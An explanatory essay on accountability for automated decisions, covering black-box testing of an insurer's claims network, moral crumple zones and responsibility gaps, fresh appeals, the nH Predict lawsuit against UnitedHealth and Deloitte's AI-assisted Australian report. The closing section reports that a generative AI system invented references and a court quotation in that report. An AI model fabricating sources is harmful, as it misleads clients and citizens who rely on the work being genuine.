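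The saved input can settle some cases by itself. If the plumber's report had been missing from it, the fault might have been in the insurer's scanner. Knowing the version matters because the vendor may have updated the network since the mistake, and would otherwise be testing a different system. The insurer's contract should require the vendor to keep old versions working for as long as customers can still complain.

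### Testing the system from outside

With these records, the insurer can run experiments on the network without knowing how it works.

An organisation can start by running the same file through the same version again. Many networks always give the same output for the same input, but systems built on language models often choose their words partly at random. If 13 of 20 runs produced "refuse" and seven produced "pay", the customer's result would have been partly due to chance. Here all 20 runs produce "refuse", so the refusal was probably not due to chance, although the network could still give the other answer up to about 14 percent of the time.

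Next, the insurer changes one input at a time. The recommendation stays at "refuse" with a smaller sum, a newer building or a different photograph, but changes to "pay" with a postcode from the other side of the river. The tester has to change the postcode everywhere it appears, including in the customer's letter, because having two addresses in the file might itself cause a refusal.

Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. If the postcode and the age of the building were each enough to produce a refusal, changing only one of them would make no difference, and both would seem irrelevant. Changing inputs in pairs would reveal this, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs require 45 paired tests, compared with ten single ones.

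One claim is also weak evidence of a wider problem, so the insurer tests matched pairs, which are two versions of a file that differ in only one respect. It randomly selects 100 past refusals from the customer's district, east of the river, and replaces each postcode with one from the west. Twelve recommendations change to "pay". When the insurer reruns the original files, no recommendations change.

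### What the postcode test proves

The test shows that the network's output depended on the postcode in those 12 cases, because nothing else differed. It doesn't yet show that eastern postcodes count against customers. All 100 files began as refusals, so every change had to be in the customer's favour. The insurer should therefore also give eastern postcodes to 100 refused files from the west. If about 12 of those also changed to "pay", the network would merely be sensitive to postcodes. If only two did, eastern postcodes would very likely count against customers.

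The test also doesn't show that all 12 refusals were wrong. Suppose an assessor decides the 12 files without seeing any recommendation and would pay nine of them. The other three refusals were correct, but they depended partly on a detail that should have been irrelevant. In the 88 cases that didn't change, the postcode may still have counted against the customer without deciding the result. If the vendor can supply the network's scores for those cases, the insurer can check them for smaller shifts.

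The test also can't show why the postcode matters. Investigators may once have concentrated on the east, so the training data contained more refusals from there. The network may be using the postcode as a sign of old plumbing, or it may be misreading postcodes that begin with a zero. The repair would be better training data in the first case, information about the actual pipes in the second, and a corrected input form in the third.

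Retraining the network without postcodes might achieve very little, because the network could still infer the district from the plumber's address or a telephone number. The postcode test would then find no changes, because the network would no longer receive a postcode, even if customers in the east fared as badly as before. To find out whether the repair worked, the insurer has to compare how often the network refuses claims from each district that blind assessors have judged valid. If the old network refused 9 percent of valid claims from the east and 2 percent from the west, and the new one refuses 8 percent and 2 percent, the repair has mostly failed.

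Interpretability would help most here. If engineers could reliably trace how the network used the postcode, they could choose the right repair the first time and see whether the retrained network was inferring the district from other details. People should decide the claims from the east until a repair has worked.

The insurer can still use the postcode test to find other customers it owes money. If it has refused 1,800 claims from the east since March, rereading them all would take 180 hours. Rerunning them with a western postcode would take a computer little time and would pick out about 216 if the rate is the same as before. A person could reread those in 22 hours. If three-quarters deserved payment, the insurer would pay about 162 people, most of whom had probably never complained. It should also reread a random sample of the other refusals, since this search finds only those that changing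 the postcode would reverse.

### Who answers for the refusals

The reviewer's name is the only one on the kitchen refusal, so the reviewer may be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology.

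This can happen even when the operator is partly to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American safety investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to address the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for an outcome if they have the power to change it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. The reviewer of the kitchen claim could have paid it and had read the plumber's report, so it is fair to ask why they gave up the right answer. A target of 20 claims an hour would be a partial excuse. But a reviewer who sees one claim at a time couldn't have known that the network treated two districts differently, so blaming them for that would make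 them a crumple zone for the system.

Some philosophers worry that nobody may be responsible for such a pattern, a situation they call a responsibility gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no public body that can account for it to citizens, or nobody who recognises a duty to prevent the harm. Peter Königs replied in 2022 that people who worry about these gaps need to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be so bad.

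The insurer's case partly supports both sides. If the vendor had tested the network carefully and the insurer had monitored it well, perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the first few wrong refusals. Someone would still owe those customers money, and the insurer can decide in advance who that is, so someone can be accountable even when nobody is to blame. The absence of blame also wouldn't last long. A manager who has seen the results of the postcode test and keeps using the network in the east is plainly to blame for the next wrong refusal.

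It is easier to hold someone liable for a mistake than to find someone who can explain it. Buijsman grants that responsibility may never really be absent, but points out that opacity can still make it very difficult to give reasons after a mistake. The decision-maker points to the system, and nobody can say why the system produced the error. For example, the head of claims can be held accountable for the postcode pattern without knowing what caused it.

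One reasonable division of duties gives each party what it can actually control.

| Who | Duties in normal use | What they answer for in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the system on different groups, disclose its weaknesses, keep old versions | Any failure to test across districts, and the repair |
| Organisation | Choose suitable uses, pay for enough review, compensate customers | Every wrong refusal, whoever caused it |
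| Manager | Set workloads, compare results between groups, suspend the system when necessary | Not noticing the difference between districts, and any delay in acting on it |
| Reviewer | Read the file, record an honest reason, report anything odd | Abandoning a right verdict without checking it |

The customer should be able to claim from the organisation first. She has no contract with the developer and shouldn't have to find out whether a programmer, a manager or a reviewer made the mistake before she gets her money.

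### An appeal that starts again

The law may entitle the customer to contest the decision, but whoever reviews the appeal can easily end up just approving the first decision again. A colleague opens the claim, sees "refuse" and the reason "Stain suggests a slow leak", and looks at the photograph. Because the photograph does show a stain, the colleague finds the reason defensible and upholds the refusal.

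When an appeal is decided afresh, a new reviewer works out what the right decision is, rather than whether the old one was acceptable. The new reviewer reads the whole file, including any new documents, and records a decision before seeing the network's output or the first reviewer's reason. They then read the refusal and the customer's argument, and respond to both in writing. They need the authority to pay without permission from whoever made or approved the first decision.

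Successful appeals should lead to an investigation, but not all of them reveal a mistake. Suppose 50 of an insurer's customers appeal in a month and 30 win. If 12 of the 30 sent a document that the insurer had never received, only 18 reversals show that someone misjudged the evidence available at the time. The insurer should record whether each reversal was due to new evidence or a misjudgment. It should also mark the file of anyone who wins, so that a later refusal goes to a person who has to write down what has changed since the appeal.

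### Allegations and findings about nH Predict

The litigation over nH Predict shows that tracing and correcting a wrong outcome is much harder when customers have to force a company to produce the records. The patients and families suing UnitedHealth had Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the American public insurance for older people. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies this and told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the company says medical directors make the decisions.

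| Statement | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals reverse more than 90 percent of denials | The patients' complaint | Alleged; UnitedHealth denies it |
| About 0.2 percent of customers appeal | The patients' complaint | Alleged; UnitedHealth says it lacks the information to confirm it |
| The company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the forecasts | The patients' complaint | Alleged; UnitedHealth denies it |
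| The denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled | A US Senate staff report | Finding of the Senate inquiry, which the court has cited |
| nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions | The patients' complaint | No court has decided |

The allegations are in the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), and the denials are in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Cofone treats the appeal and reversal rates as facts that the company knew, but the 0.2 percent figure has a weak basis because the complaint's footnote for it cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

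Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a critic's account of the case, reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of those denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between about 10 and 98 percent of all denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were mistakes. The complaint's "90% error rate" is likewise the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong.

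One plaintiff's story also suggests that a single successful appeal may achieve little. According to the complaint, Glennette Kell was in a nursing facility with her leg immobilised when UnitedHealth ended her coverage in September 2023. An independent reviewer restored it on September 27, but the company had sent a second denial the day before, and another notice followed on October 5. The reviewer upheld the denial on October 10 and again on October 24, and Kell paid about $10,000 herself. Her case doesn't show that every denial was wrong, since the same independent body ruled both for and against her. UnitedHealth admits that such reviewers can overturn its denials, but rejects the claim that appeals are generally futile.

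In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them. The two that survived are based on the insurance contract, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case is largely about whether people really made them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, reflects this. Besides staff performance records and documents from its AI review board, UnitedHealth had to hand over:

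- policies and training materials for nursing-facility claims from January 2017, more than two years before it says it began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs could compare its practices before and after
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement
- any savings it had projected when it bought the company that made the tool.

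The court did not require disclosure of nH Predict's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. They might matter a great deal to someone trying to find out why the tool forecast a particular number of days for one patient. The court left open whether UnitedHealth used the tool to decide coverage.

Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that UnitedHealth received an extra 30 days to produce tens of thousands of documents. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally limits lawsuits that would in effect change rates filed with a regulator. The court agreed on September 1 and, in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until October 14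 to disclose their experts.

The Georgetown Litigation Tracker lists 49 major filings up to September 18, 2026. None of them decides whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts or whether the case can proceed as a class action. By then, almost three years after the case began, the estates of Carol Clemens and William Hull had replaced them as plaintiffs. Both were alive when the complaint was amended in 2024.

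### Deloitte's false references

In Australia, a reader found errors in an AI-assisted report without needing a court order. The consulting firm Deloitte had charged a government department about A$440,000 for the report, which was about a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Soon after the department published it in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of, and which did not exist. In October that year, the Associated Press reported that the report also cited nonexistent research papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

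Rudge could check the report without knowing which AI system Deloitte had used or how it worked, because anyone can look up a book in a library catalogue or search a published judgment for a sentence. Deloitte could have made the same checks before delivering the report. At five minutes each, even 150 references would have taken one person less than two working days. By contrast, a patient's family can't look up how many days of nursing care the patient needed.

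Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The firm took at least partial responsibility for the errors, although nobody had explained why the model invented those particular sources.

The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge was less sure, because in several places the new version replaced one false reference with five or more real ones. This suggested to Rudge that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. Someone still has to read a book to find out whether it supports a claim, because a library catalogue can only show that the book exists.
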